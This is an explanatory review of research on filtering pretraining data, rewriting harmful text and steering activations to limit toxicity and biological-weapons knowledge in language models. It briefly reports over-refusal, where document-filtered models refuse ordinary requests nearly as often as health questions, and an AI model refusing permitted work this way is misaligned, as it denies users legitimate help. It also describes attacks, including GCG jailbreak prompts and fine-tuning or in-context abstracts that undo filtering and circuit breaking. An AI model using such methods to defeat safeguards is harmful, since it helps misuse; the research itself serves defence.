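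### Toxicity and loss after steering

Inference-time intervention is a form of activation steering that directly changes only selected attention heads, which should limit side effects. Li and colleagues introduced it in 2023 to make models more truthful. In the toxicity experiment, they chose 30 heads and shifted their activations away from toxicity as the model generated text, at strengths of 4 (weak), 8 (medium) and 12 (strong).

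They compared steering with several other methods. The simplest was a prompt that told the model to be respectful and avoid toxic content. MEDA and INST, two methods from 2023, label the training text with its toxicity, so that the operator can later ask for text with a non-toxic label. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model further on example replies, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trained it to favour the better of two replies.

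Li and colleagues drew 3,000 prompts each from ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, a set of unfinished passages that tend to elicit toxic continuations. The Perspective API rated the toxicity of the output from 0 to 100. They measured general damage by the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better in all three columns.

| Training data and method | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
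| **C4 only** | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| MEDA | 22.0 | 28.3 | 2.71 |
| INST | 19.0 | 30.1 | 2.73 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 28.0 | 2.68 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 29.7 | 2.71 |
| **With 10% 4chan text** | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
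| Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 37.6 | 25.8 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 27.5 | 13.0 | 2.73 |

Without intervention, the model trained with 4chan text was clearly more toxic. Weak steering reversed the order, bringing that model down to 16.3 on ToxiGen, against 36.3 for the C4 model, at almost the same loss. A prompt also worked better on the model trained with 4chan text, so even a business without access to the activations could benefit.

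The same steering strength raises the two models' losses by different amounts, so it is fairer to compare results with similar losses. The 4chan model had a loss of 2.85 under medium steering, and the C4 model had a loss of 2.88 under strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Its advantage on RealToxicityPrompts therefore holds under mild steering but disappears under stronger steering.

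ToxiGen may also be the easier test. The probes were trained on ToxiGen texts, so if the steering directions came from those probes, the method was tuned to that kind of text. RealToxicityPrompts would then be a better test of how steering works on new material.

On RealToxicityPrompts, DPO brought the 4chan model's score to 13.0 at a loss of 2.73, while steering brought it to 14.3 at a loss of 2.85. But steering did much better than DPO on ToxiGen. The experiment therefore gives stronger support for keeping some toxic text than for using steering to deal with it.

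Strong steering gave the lowest toxicity on both tests, but it raised the 4chan model's loss from 2.62 to 3.23. This means its perplexity rose from about 14 to 25, so the model became much worse at predicting ordinary text.

### The smile-shaped curve

As the share of 4chan text grew from 0% to 20%, toxicity on ToxiGen rose in the unsteered models, but in the steered models it fell until the share reached 10% and then rose. Beyond 10%, the steered models lost some of the benefit but were still less toxic than the steered C4 model. Toxicity after DPO followed a similar curve and was lowest at 15% on ToxiGen and at 10% on RealToxicityPrompts. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment instead of copying theirs.

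A cleaner direction alone cannot explain the reversal, because recognition of toxic text kept improving as the share of 4chan text rose, and the probes did well in the 25% model. The curve may combine two opposite effects. Training on more toxic text makes a model easier to steer away from producing such text, but also makes it more inclined to produce it, and past some point the second effect outweighs the first.

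The 4chan text did little harm to general ability before steering. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks stayed between 51% and 52%, whatever share of the training data came from 4chan. Among models trained on the same number of tokens, MMLU scores rose from 31.2% with no 4chan text to 32.8% at a 20% share, then fell to 31.4% at 25%. Random guessing scores 25%, so these small models had little knowledge to lose. For steered models, Li and colleagues report only the loss, so the effect of steering on benchmark scores is unknown.

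### How far the result carries

Olmo-1B is small, and developers now train on trillions of tokens, so even a filtered corpus contains a lot of toxic text. If a ten-trillion-token corpus were as toxic as C4, at the 0.6% that Welbl and colleagues estimated, it would contain 60 billion toxic tokens, more than twice the total that any of the Olmo models were trained on. A large model may therefore develop a clean direction without added toxic data if the total amount of toxic text is what matters, but adding more could still help if the share matters. We can't tell which matters from the tiny model, because adding data from one generator raised both the amount and the share.

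The Perspective API scored the output, and if it shares the bias that Xu and colleagues found in toxicity classifiers, a steered model could get a better score by avoiding any mention of the groups in the ToxiGen prompts. The probes were trained on human labels, so the steering is less likely to have copied the classifier's errors, but no human readers rated the output. The damage to text about particular groups could also be greater than the average loss suggests.

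An attacker who gets past the steering reaches a more toxic model than filtering would have produced. Without steering, the 4chan model scored 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts, nearly 50% higher than the C4 model's 31.2. This matters most for open models, because anyone hosting one can leave the steering out. DPO suits open models better because it changes the weights, although later fine-tuning may weaken its effect.

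Li and colleagues also tried GCG, an automated attack that uses access to the weights to search for prompts that elicit harmful replies. It succeeded on 80% of 200 requests with the C4 model and 82% with the 4chan model. Strong steering lowered these rates to 46% and 38.5%. Steering clearly made the attack harder, but with only 200 requests, the 7.5-point gap between the steered models could easily be chance. The steered 4chan model was also more damaged, and some attacks on it may have failed because it wrote poorer text.

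Dangerous knowledge is a harder case than toxicity. Toxicity is mostly a way of writing, and a moderator wants a model that understands insults but does not write them. A model that understands instructions for a weapon is dangerous because of that knowledge. Training on such instructions might produce a cleaner direction to steer along, but it would also teach them to the model, and a copy without steering could supply them. Li and colleagues tested only toxicity and leave other kinds of unwanted data to future work.

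### Low-quality text and unlimited compute

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (May 2026), Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto find that a sufficiently large model, trained for long enough, does best on unfiltered web text. This may seem to strengthen the case against filtering. The title refers to Richard Sutton's argument that simple methods eventually overtake human-designed ones as computing power grows.

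They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters that developers use to select good training text.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | Documents that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2% |
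| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar filters | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that survive deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

The best choice depended on compute. With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst results, and a model with 15 million parameters seemed unlikely ever to do better on it than on the four looser selections. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample overtook all five selections after enough training. The main reason is that filtering leaves too little text. DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 14 million of the 670 million tokens, and a large model soon learns all it can from rereading them. Even when Mohri and colleagues expanded this selection to 100 million tokens, the unfiltered sample eventually gave better results.

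Larger samples required more training before the unfiltered text won. With a one-billion-parameter model, it overtook RefinedWeb after about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, three passes through a two-billion-token sample and ten through a ten-billion-token sample. By extrapolation, unfiltered text from a 240-trillion-token crawl would overtake RefinedWeb at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 2,000 times the researchers' figure of 5 × 10²⁶ for the largest current training runs. Filtering for quality therefore still makes sense. Longpre and colleagues also found that removing the lowest-quality 9% of C4 improved question answering by 2.5% on average in their 1.5-billion-parameter models.

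Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. Suppose that the data contain k separate patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σₖ, and that a linear model can represent r of them. Apart from random noise, its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ.

If r is smaller than k, junk takes up space that useful patterns need, and the weakest patterns are lost. Once r reaches k, the error is zero and the junk does no harm. Real language models are not linear, but experiments with artificial junk fit this account. The researchers added documents with their words in random order, and this eventually improved the 330-million-parameter model, since a scrambled sentence about the capital of France still puts "France" near "Paris".

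These results don't show that harmful text is safe to keep. The researchers measured loss on three collections of ordinary text and scores on general benchmarks, but did not test for toxic output or dangerous knowledge. They define harmful data as text that states false answers, such as a wrong capital city, so a detailed and accurate weapon recipe would count as good data. When they searched for false answers on four school and university subjects, they found at least ten times as many documents supporting the right answer as contradicting it.

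Developers remove low-quality text because they fear that a model will learn too little from it, whereas with dangerous text they fear that it will learn too much. Evidence that large models extract useful information even from scrambled documents makes it more worrying when a filter misses a few weapons documents. It also makes it more harmful for a crude safety filter to delete acceptable text, because that text becomes more valuable as compute grows faster than the supply of text.

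### Rewriting harmful text instead of deleting it

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) try to keep the information in harmful documents but change how it is presented. They scored web documents from 0 (suitable for all audiences) to 5 (overtly harmful) and left those scoring 0 unchanged. A language model rewrote documents scoring 1 to 3 as podcasts, textbook chapters or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. From documents scoring 4 or 5, it made dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, then turned these dialogues into short moral lessons.

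Maini and colleagues give the example of a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, rewritten as a conversation in which a parent tells a child about lynching and racism. The opening they print mentions neither Duluth nor 1920, which shows how rewriting can remove specific facts while keeping the general lesson.

They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different mixtures, then fine-tuned them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Next, they fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals. The table shows how often the final models complied with harmful requests. The benchmark average and the score on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, come from separate capability tests.

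| Pretraining text | Harmful requests answered | Benchmark average | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% | 35.2% |
| Score 0 only | 43.8% | 42.7% | 34.6% |
| Score 0 and rewritten text | 33.6% | 43.5% | 33.0% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | – | – |
| The same, with refusals and moral lessons | 20.0% | 42.9% | 33.3% |

Training the model on only the safest text made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. Maini and colleagues attribute this to the lack of unsafe material in training, which left the model without learned responses to it. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' finding that some exposure makes later control easier. But the test measures whether a model complies, and the judge is not instructed to check whether the answer would work. A filter that removed the knowledge needed to build a weapon could therefore make the answers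 useless without changing the compliance rate.

The largest further improvement came from labels, much as in MEDA and INST. Maini and colleagues inserted a special marker at random places in harmful training text. While the model writes, the operator can discard the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Models trained with the marker answered about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for models that saw it only during fine-tuning, so the label seems to work best if the model learns it together with the harmful text.

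Rewriting unsafe text did not clearly preserve more facts than deleting it. The TriviaQA score fell by 0.6 points when the researchers deleted the text and by 2.2 when they added the rewritten version, although the benchmark average rose slightly. The evidence on over-refusal is also unclear. Maini and colleagues mention a modest increase in over-refusal in their introduction but report none in their results, which come from 300 harmless requests.

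False positives have a different effect under this scheme. The final scoring system used the higher of two classifiers' scores to miss as little as possible, and it overestimated the risk of many harmless documents. If such a document scores between 1 and 3, the model still learns from a rewritten version. A higher score is worse: one classifier the researchers tried gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing self-harm and radiation. In the full scheme, that score would have turned the article into a lesson in refusing.

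## Removing documents about biological weapons: Deep Ignorance

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works poorly against habits such as toxicity but well against dangerous knowledge, because a model can learn precise facts only from the few documents that contain them. When they attacked two models from Maini and colleagues' *Safety Pretraining* with prompts full of worked examples, the model trained on filtered text was more vulnerable.

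*Deep Ignorance* removed documents about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on what remained. It tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions written by subject experts. The questions, on topics such as virology methods and the history of bioterrorism, are harmless in themselves but serve as a proxy for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

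### The blocklist and the classifier

WMDP also comes with 24,453 research papers on these proxy subjects and 66,360 on general biology. Meta's language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and classified each term as relevant or irrelevant to biological risk. Deep Ignorance kept a term if at least 40% of its occurrences in the labelled papers were in proxy papers. A term could therefore make the list even if it appeared more often in general biology papers, which helps explain entries such as "bioinformatics".

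A document with fewer than two listed terms stays in the training data. In the two-stage version, the rest go to ModernBERT-Large, a small language model that the researchers fine-tuned as a classifier on 198,184 labelled documents. Most of the expert-labelled examples were research papers, so the researchers used Llama to rewrite some of them as lectures, articles and exams to help the classifier recognise the same material in other formats. The classifier scores long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if any chunk scores above the threshold. Rathi and Radford try to avoid losing the rest of the document by filtering single tokens.

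The blocklist-only version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms. Training started with 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, nearly a quarter of it from academic papers. Developers call this second stage annealing. The researchers could use a different filter in each stage.

| Version | Web documents removed | Annealing documents removed | Compute for filtering, as a share of training |
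|---|---|---|---|
| Blocklist only | 8.42% | 9.36% | Negligible |
| Blocklist, with classifier added for annealing | 8.42% | 4.96% | 0.61% |
| Blocklist and classifier throughout | – | 4.96% | 0.83% |

The blocklist needs only ordinary processors, and the researchers left this work out of their estimate because it takes so little computation. About half of the 0.83% went to rewriting papers for the classifier's training set, which a developer would need to do only once.

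O'Brien and colleagues report the blocklist's recall (98%) and precision (58%, or 44% with web documents added) on labelled test sets, but not the classifier's. They did not measure either stage on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would be too much work. The two-stage version cannot have higher recall than the blocklist, since the classifier receives only what the blocklist flags. Its precision should be higher if most of the documents the classifier lets through are acceptable. In the annealing data, the classifier let through 47% of the documents the blocklist flagged.

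Of the roughly 75,000 web documents in the classifier's training set that the blocklist had flagged, Llama labelled only 8,538 (11%) as containing proxy knowledge. This suggests that the blocklist's precision on ordinary web text is about 11%. Its precision on the test set was higher, at 44%, because that set also contained thousands of proxy papers, which are rare on the web. If Llama's labels are right and the sample is typical, about 31 million of the roughly 35 million web documents removed in the blocklist-only version were acceptable.

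A looser version of the two-stage filter, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5 instead of 0.0105, removed 0.94% of the web documents, about a ninth of what the blocklist flagged. This supports the same conclusion, but not independently, because the classifier was trained partly on Llama's labels.

Even with the stricter threshold, the classifier made obvious mistakes. For example, it removed a report on oil prices during the Omicron wave, a Wikipedia article about a basketball tournament that ended early because of COVID-19, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. It also removed a review of whether infections contribute to Crohn's disease. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates.

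All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the researchers had to replace the text they filtered out. For annealing with the two-stage filter, they used documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had cleared. Much of this text was ordinary biology and medicine, so the share of scientific text stayed about the same.

### Test results

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Three other language models could answer 405 of the WMDP-Bio questions from the options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those and kept the other 868. They also ran a completion test of 1,076 questions, which presents each option separately and counts the one the model gives the highest probability as its answer. Random guessing would score 25% on either test.

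Deep Ignorance measured general ability with MMLU, LAMBADA, PIQA (a test of physical common sense) and HellaSwag (a test of picking the most likely continuation of an everyday scene). In the table, lower is better in the first two score columns and higher is better in the others.

| Version | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, completion | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
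| No filter | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% |
| Classifier added for annealing | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| Classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 78.4% | 51.8% | 55.4% |

All three filters brought the completion score close to guessing. On multiple choice, the best filter only halved the model's margin over guessing, from 18 points to 9. The filtered models may have kept some proxy knowledge, or they may still have used clues in the answer options.

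The blocklist-only version scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU than the unfiltered model, and the version with the classifier added for annealing scored almost the same as the unfiltered model. Small differences are unreliable because Deep Ignorance trained one model per version. For example, using the more selective filter on the web text as well should have preserved more knowledge, but that model scored about a point lower on MMLU. The seven-point gain on LAMBADA is also doubtful, since the unfiltered model scores 51.9% on that test elsewhere in the paper.

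Removing these documents should hurt performance most in biology. Deep Ignorance plots results on MMLU's high-school and college biology questions separately and describes the effects on general performance as minor, but it does not give exact scores for these subjects.

### Is filtering too little the commoner error?

In a blog post about the project, O'Brien and colleagues write that the results moved them towards the view that developers should worry more about filtering too little than too much. They had removed about 10% of the training data, much of it harmless, and most benchmark scores barely changed.

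That is good evidence that a crude filter doesn't ruin a model, but much weaker evidence that the filter removed little useful biology, because the benchmarks could hardly have detected a loss of specialist knowledge. PIQA, LAMBADA and HellaSwag test everyday reasoning and reading. MMLU includes school and college biology, which appears widely in textbooks and web pages, many of which would contain fewer than two listed terms. Most of what the filter removed from the annealing data came from a collection of academic papers. One was about small RNA molecules in patients with hepatitis B, and a model could know none of this research and score just as well on MMLU.

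The test of harmless biology also leaves out MMLU's virology and medical genetics questions, because they overlap with WMDP-Bio. This makes sense if the aim is to separate the knowledge to be removed from the knowledge to be kept, but it leaves WMDP-Bio as the main measure of virology knowledge, and a lower score on WMDP-Bio counts as success. One of its questions is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, and a gene-therapy researcher would want a model to answer it correctly.

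Chance could also hide a moderate loss. On a test of 450 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so a real drop of three points could easily go unnoticed. The models were weak, so they had less specialist knowledge to lose than stronger models would. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on the full WMDP-Bio test, to save money for more filtering experiments.

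O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much data may have effects that standard benchmarks miss. They trained and released a version with a threshold of 0.5, which removed about a ninth as many web documents as the blocklist, but left it out of their main tests. If this version had lowered WMDP-Bio scores as far as the blocklist did, most of the blocklist's removals would have been unnecessary.

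### Anthropic's filter

Anthropic published a similar experiment in the same month, August 2025, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen and colleagues first compared several ways to find harmful documents. They had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate some by answering WMDP questions (harmful) and MMLU questions on chemistry and biology (harmless). The best classifier was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with instructions about what to flag, which reached an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model, fine-tuned on labelled examples, reached 0.94 and needed little enough compute to run over the whole pretraining dataset.

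They then trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Both models in a pair trained on the same number of examples, because the researchers drew the filtered set from a larger pool. This also replaced the removed documents, but with any documents that passed the filter, not specifically biology ones.

The classifiers' test scores were a poor guide to how much the filtered models knew about weapons. When the researchers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recheck documents that the small classifier had flagged, the filtered model knew slightly more about weapons than the unfiltered one. They suspect that real web documents differ too much from the ones Claude wrote for the test. Adding a list of dangerous names and substances did not consistently help either, so they chose the small classifier alone.

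At a threshold of 0.939, this filter cut the model's margin over guessing on WMDP by a third, with no significant loss in chemistry and biology, mathematics, code, prose or MMLU as a whole. Chen and colleagues chose this threshold after comparing results at several, so the result may slightly overstate how well the filter works. They also do not report what share of the data the filter removed. Two classifiers can give very different scores to the same document, so the high threshold alone does not show that this filter was milder than O'Brien and colleagues', which used a threshold of 0.0105.

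MMLU's science questions can show damage to a model's knowledge of general chemistry and biology, but not to its knowledge of the specialised research closest to weapons. The test in *Deep Ignorance* has much the same limitation.

### The dispute over neighbouring science

Anthropic later decided against relying on this approach for chemical and biological weapons. Jerry Wei, who works on misuse safeguards there, said that removing only text directly about such weapons changed what models could do fairly little, and that broader filtering had mixed results. He thought an effective filter would probably have to remove a very wide range of biology and chemistry, and he was not sure the added safety would be worth the loss to science. The company preferred to screen conversations with classifiers, as it now does for biology on Claude Fable 5.

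One of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers replied that Wei's account left out the details needed to judge it: whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or several stages of filtering, how much related knowledge the models lost for a given drop in dangerous knowledge, and whether Anthropic had replaced the removed documents with related harmless ones. The researcher said that in *Deep Ignorance*, replacing the flagged documents with extra general biology had repaired most of the damage to harmless knowledge.

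The published scores are consistent with this but don't prove it. The blocklist-only version lost 1.7 points on MMLU, and the version with replacement in annealing lost 0.1. But the second version also kept nearly half of the annealing documents that the blocklist had flagged, and the researchers did not test replacement separately. General biology also can't restore knowledge that appears only in specialist papers, so a model might recover its college biology and still be much less useful to a virologist.

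The two sides may also have judged filters by different standards. The *Deep Ignorance* researcher counted a near-random WMDP score with little loss on MMLU biology as a success. Wei wanted assurance that a far more capable model would not help with a weapon, even if it could search for information. Such a model might also infer the missing facts from the science left in its training data, though neither side offered a test of this.

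There is very little published evidence from the largest models, though it could settle much of the argument. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, says that AI companies could easily run such studies but keep their pretraining secret because of competition and copyright risks. OpenAI has disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity text for an open-weight model, but O'Brien and colleagues note that no leading developer has given precise details of how much it filtered or how it judged the result.

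The researcher who replied to Wei suggested avoiding the tradeoff by producing two models. Nearly everyone would use a model trained on filtered data, while registered biologists would get a copy trained further on the removed text. Anthropic has tested a way to get both from a single training run. Its method, GRAM, directs what the model learns about a subject such as virology into a separate module that the developer can delete. Deleting a module worked about as well as never training on the subject and did not reduce general performance. The operator could then decide after training who gets the virology module.

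### Relearning and looking things up

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which works through the model's activations. It trains small sets of added weights at several layers so that harmful text produces activations at right angles to the original ones, while activations for harmless text change little. Unlike ordinary steering, it needs no intervention while the model runs. Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version of WMDP-Bio and slightly worse on the completion version. Both had only minor effects on general ability.

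The filtered and circuit-broken models differed once they were trained further. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking, even though the text had nothing to do with biological threats. The same fine-tuning did not raise the filtered models' WMDP-Bio scores.

The researchers fine-tuned the models on WMDP's proxy papers for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models learned some of the missing knowledge but still scored below the unfiltered model. This attack took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, so the need for computing power would not stop a determined attacker. The researchers think the difficulty of getting good training data might, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) argues that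 keeping harmful data out of training does not by itself guarantee that a model will be slow to learn it later.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make relearning harder by adding false information. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the proxy papers with deliberate errors, then mixed these versions into the annealing data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised WMDP-Bio scores. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the model better at exploiting clues in the test.

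Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using dangerous text that someone puts in the prompt. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote from the abstracts of proxy papers. The filtered models scored close to guessing without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Web search could supply such text automatically, so Wei expected filtering to become less useful as models do more of their own research.

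Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts, so here changing the activations gave protection that filtering could not. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract defeated every combination of defences. O'Brien says in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, and he worries that companies treat it as a robust solution.

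A filtered model can still use text in its prompt, which could be an advantage for an operator that keeps the model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such an operator could connect the model to a database of sensitive research only when serving trusted users. A vaccine researcher could then get help with papers that the filter had removed, although the model would still lack any background knowledge it would have gained by training on them.

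## Removing tokens instead of whole documents

The biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* deletes a whole document if any part of it looks dangerous. Rathi and Radford measured how accurately document filtering removes medical text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Their document classifier flagged 18% of the documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. About 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token, so at least 59% contained medical text and still passed the filter.

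The models in this study had at most 1.8 billion parameters and were too small to show dangerous capabilities, so the researchers removed medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep biology, the most closely related subject. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology, virology and medical genetics as medicine, but not public health, psychology or biochemistry without a medical use.

### Labelling single tokens

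Rathi and Radford took their token labels from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a language model's activation h as a sum of features:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

Each d is a fixed direction, b is a constant vector, and each f gives the strength of one feature. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero for any given token. Because so few features are active at once, many features correspond to a recognisable subject. An operator could steer along such a direction, but here the researchers only read the strengths.

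The researchers used an autoencoder with about 16,000 features for Google's model Gemma 2 9B. One language model described each feature in words, and another picked out the medical ones. After discarding features with unreliable descriptions, the researchers had 600 left. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of these features were unusually strong, four standard deviations above their average. They required two because general health features also respond to words from biochemistry. They then extended the label to any neighbouring token on which at least one medical feature was active, and repeated this step until nothing changed. For example, the label can spread from "catheter" to the words "insert the" before it.

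Running a nine-billion-parameter model over a whole pretraining corpus would take too much compute, so the researchers used the labels to train a less compute-intensive classifier on 8.2 million tokens. The classifier combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, with a linear probe on the activations of both. On web pages it reached an F1 score of 0.894, compared with 0.812 for a probe on ModernBERT-Large, a larger general-purpose model. Both scores measure agreement with the autoencoder's labels, which contain mistakes.

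### Skipping a token or hiding it

In ordinary pretraining, every token contributes to the loss. Loss masking gives each token xₜ a weight mₜ, which is 0 if the classifier flagged the token and 1 otherwise:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Suppose the classifier flags "inserted the catheter" in "The nurse inserted the catheter before lunch". The model isn't trained to predict those three words, but they remain in its input when it is trained to predict "before lunch". It can therefore learn a little about catheters from predicting the words that follow.

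Token removal closes this gap by hiding the three words, but the model then has to learn "before lunch" from an incomplete sentence. A false positive should also do more harm under removal, because a wrongly flagged word no longer helps the model understand the rest of the text.

### The threshold sweep

To compare token and document filtering fairly, Rathi and Radford varied the thresholds of both classifiers so that each filtered between 3% and 50% of all tokens. They trained models with 521 million parameters on the filtered data and measured the loss on medical papers from PubMed and biology papers from bioRxiv. A good filter makes the loss high on the medical papers and keeps it low on the biology papers.

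At any given medical loss, token filtering produced a lower biology loss than document filtering. It removed as much medicine while preserving more biology, which in classifier terms is higher precision at the same recall. Because this held across the sweep, a developer could not have made document filtering as good just by choosing a better threshold.

The test somewhat favours token filtering. The researchers used the autoencoder method to strip unrelated tokens from the test papers, so medical words in a biology paper presumably did not count towards its biology loss, even though a biologist who studies viruses also needs those words.

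### How to read a slowdown of 7,000 times

Rathi and Radford express the damage to medical knowledge as wasted compute. They trained a series of unfiltered models of different sizes and plotted medical loss against training compute C. On logarithmic axes the points lie close to a straight line, which means that

L ≈ aC^(−α)

for some constants a and α. They then took the loss of a filtered model, trained with compute C_f, and read off the compute C_b at which an unfiltered model would reach the same loss. The slowdown is C_f/C_b.

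With token removal, a 1.8-billion-parameter model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute, a slowdown of more than 7,000 times. The slowdown with document filtering was about 30 times.

Such figures are large partly because loss falls slowly as compute grows. A slowdown of S corresponds to a loss S^α times as high as the unfiltered model's. If α were 0.05, a slowdown of 7,000 would mean a loss 56% higher, and a slowdown of 30 would mean a loss 19% higher. The 7,000 figure also seems to be extrapolated. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Compute grows roughly with the square of model size in this kind of training, so the largest model used about 900 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model with one 7,000th of the largest model's compute would be smaller than any in the series.

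The trend with size does not depend on the exact figure. As the models grew, medical loss fell more slowly in the filtered models than in the unfiltered ones, so the slowdown increased. In these experiments, filtering became more effective with scale, and token filtering worked better than document filtering at every size.

### Exams and health questions

Loss may not reliably measure what masking achieves, because masking acts directly on the loss. Rathi and Radford therefore also tested their largest models on multiple-choice exams. The filtered models scored close to chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam. Token filtering lowered scores on the licensing exam and the medical part of MMLU more than document filtering did. Token filtering also slightly lowered biology scores but had no effect on other sciences or the humanities.

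The researchers also had the models write free-form answers to common health questions, which Claude Sonnet 4 judged. Token filtering made answers three or four times less relevant and coherent, and made correct answers 10 to 20 times less common (the paper gives different figures in different places). Document filtering did less damage. On general instructions, all the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one.

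Many of the wrong answers were fluent. The model trained with loss masking attributed botulism in adults to bullying, peer pressure and social media. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, the token-removal model described both as a lack of heat. A model that has lost its medical knowledge but still gives medical advice may be worse for an ordinary user than one that refuses.

### Teaching the filtered model to refuse

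Rathi and Radford next fine-tuned the models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. On new health questions, the token-removal model refused about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more general requests. The model trained with loss masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused general requests almost as often as health questions. In a second version of the test, the models produced a single special token to refuse, and document filtering caused much less over-refusal, so this over-refusal may depend on the form of training.

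These results seem to conflict with Longpre and colleagues' finding that models trained on less toxic text are worse at recognising toxicity. Rathi and Radford's explanation is that the two tasks differ. To refuse medical questions, a model only has to detect words it has hardly been trained on. Toxic messages mostly use familiar words, and the model has to learn from examples to recognise when those words are used in a hostile way.

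The researchers found further support for this explanation when they trained linear probes on the activations of small models to tell papers on neurology from papers on infectious disease. Probes on token-filtered models did much worse than probes on the unfiltered model, although both separated medical from non-medical text about equally well. The filtered models had apparently learned to represent medicine as a single unfamiliar subject. An operator could train such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it refuse only those about infectious disease. Steering would probably have the same difficulty, since it also needs a direction that separates the two subjects.

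The researchers compared filtering with RMU, a method that fine-tunes a finished model so that text on the subject to be forgotten produces activations close to a random vector. Like circuit breaking, RMU changes how the model represents a subject without removing any training data. An attacker can try to undo either method by training the model on medical text until its loss matches the unfiltered model's. At 1.8 billion parameters, this took 13 times as many tokens for the token-removal model as for the RMU model, 3 times as many for the loss-masking model, and 1.5 times as many for the document-filtering model.

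### Wrong labels

To find out how much mistakes matter, Rathi and Radford flipped some of the classifier's labels at random. If a classifier has accuracy a and the researchers flip a share r of its labels, the new error rate is

1 − a(1 − r) − r(1 − a).

The labels were originally 89% accurate, so flipping one in ten raises the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the labels were poor.

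A developer who has only a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all of the medical text and a good deal of acceptable text, but a large enough model can still learn the acceptable material from what remains. This worked in models of up to 521 million parameters, though it also raised the loss on non-medical text and requires more compute.

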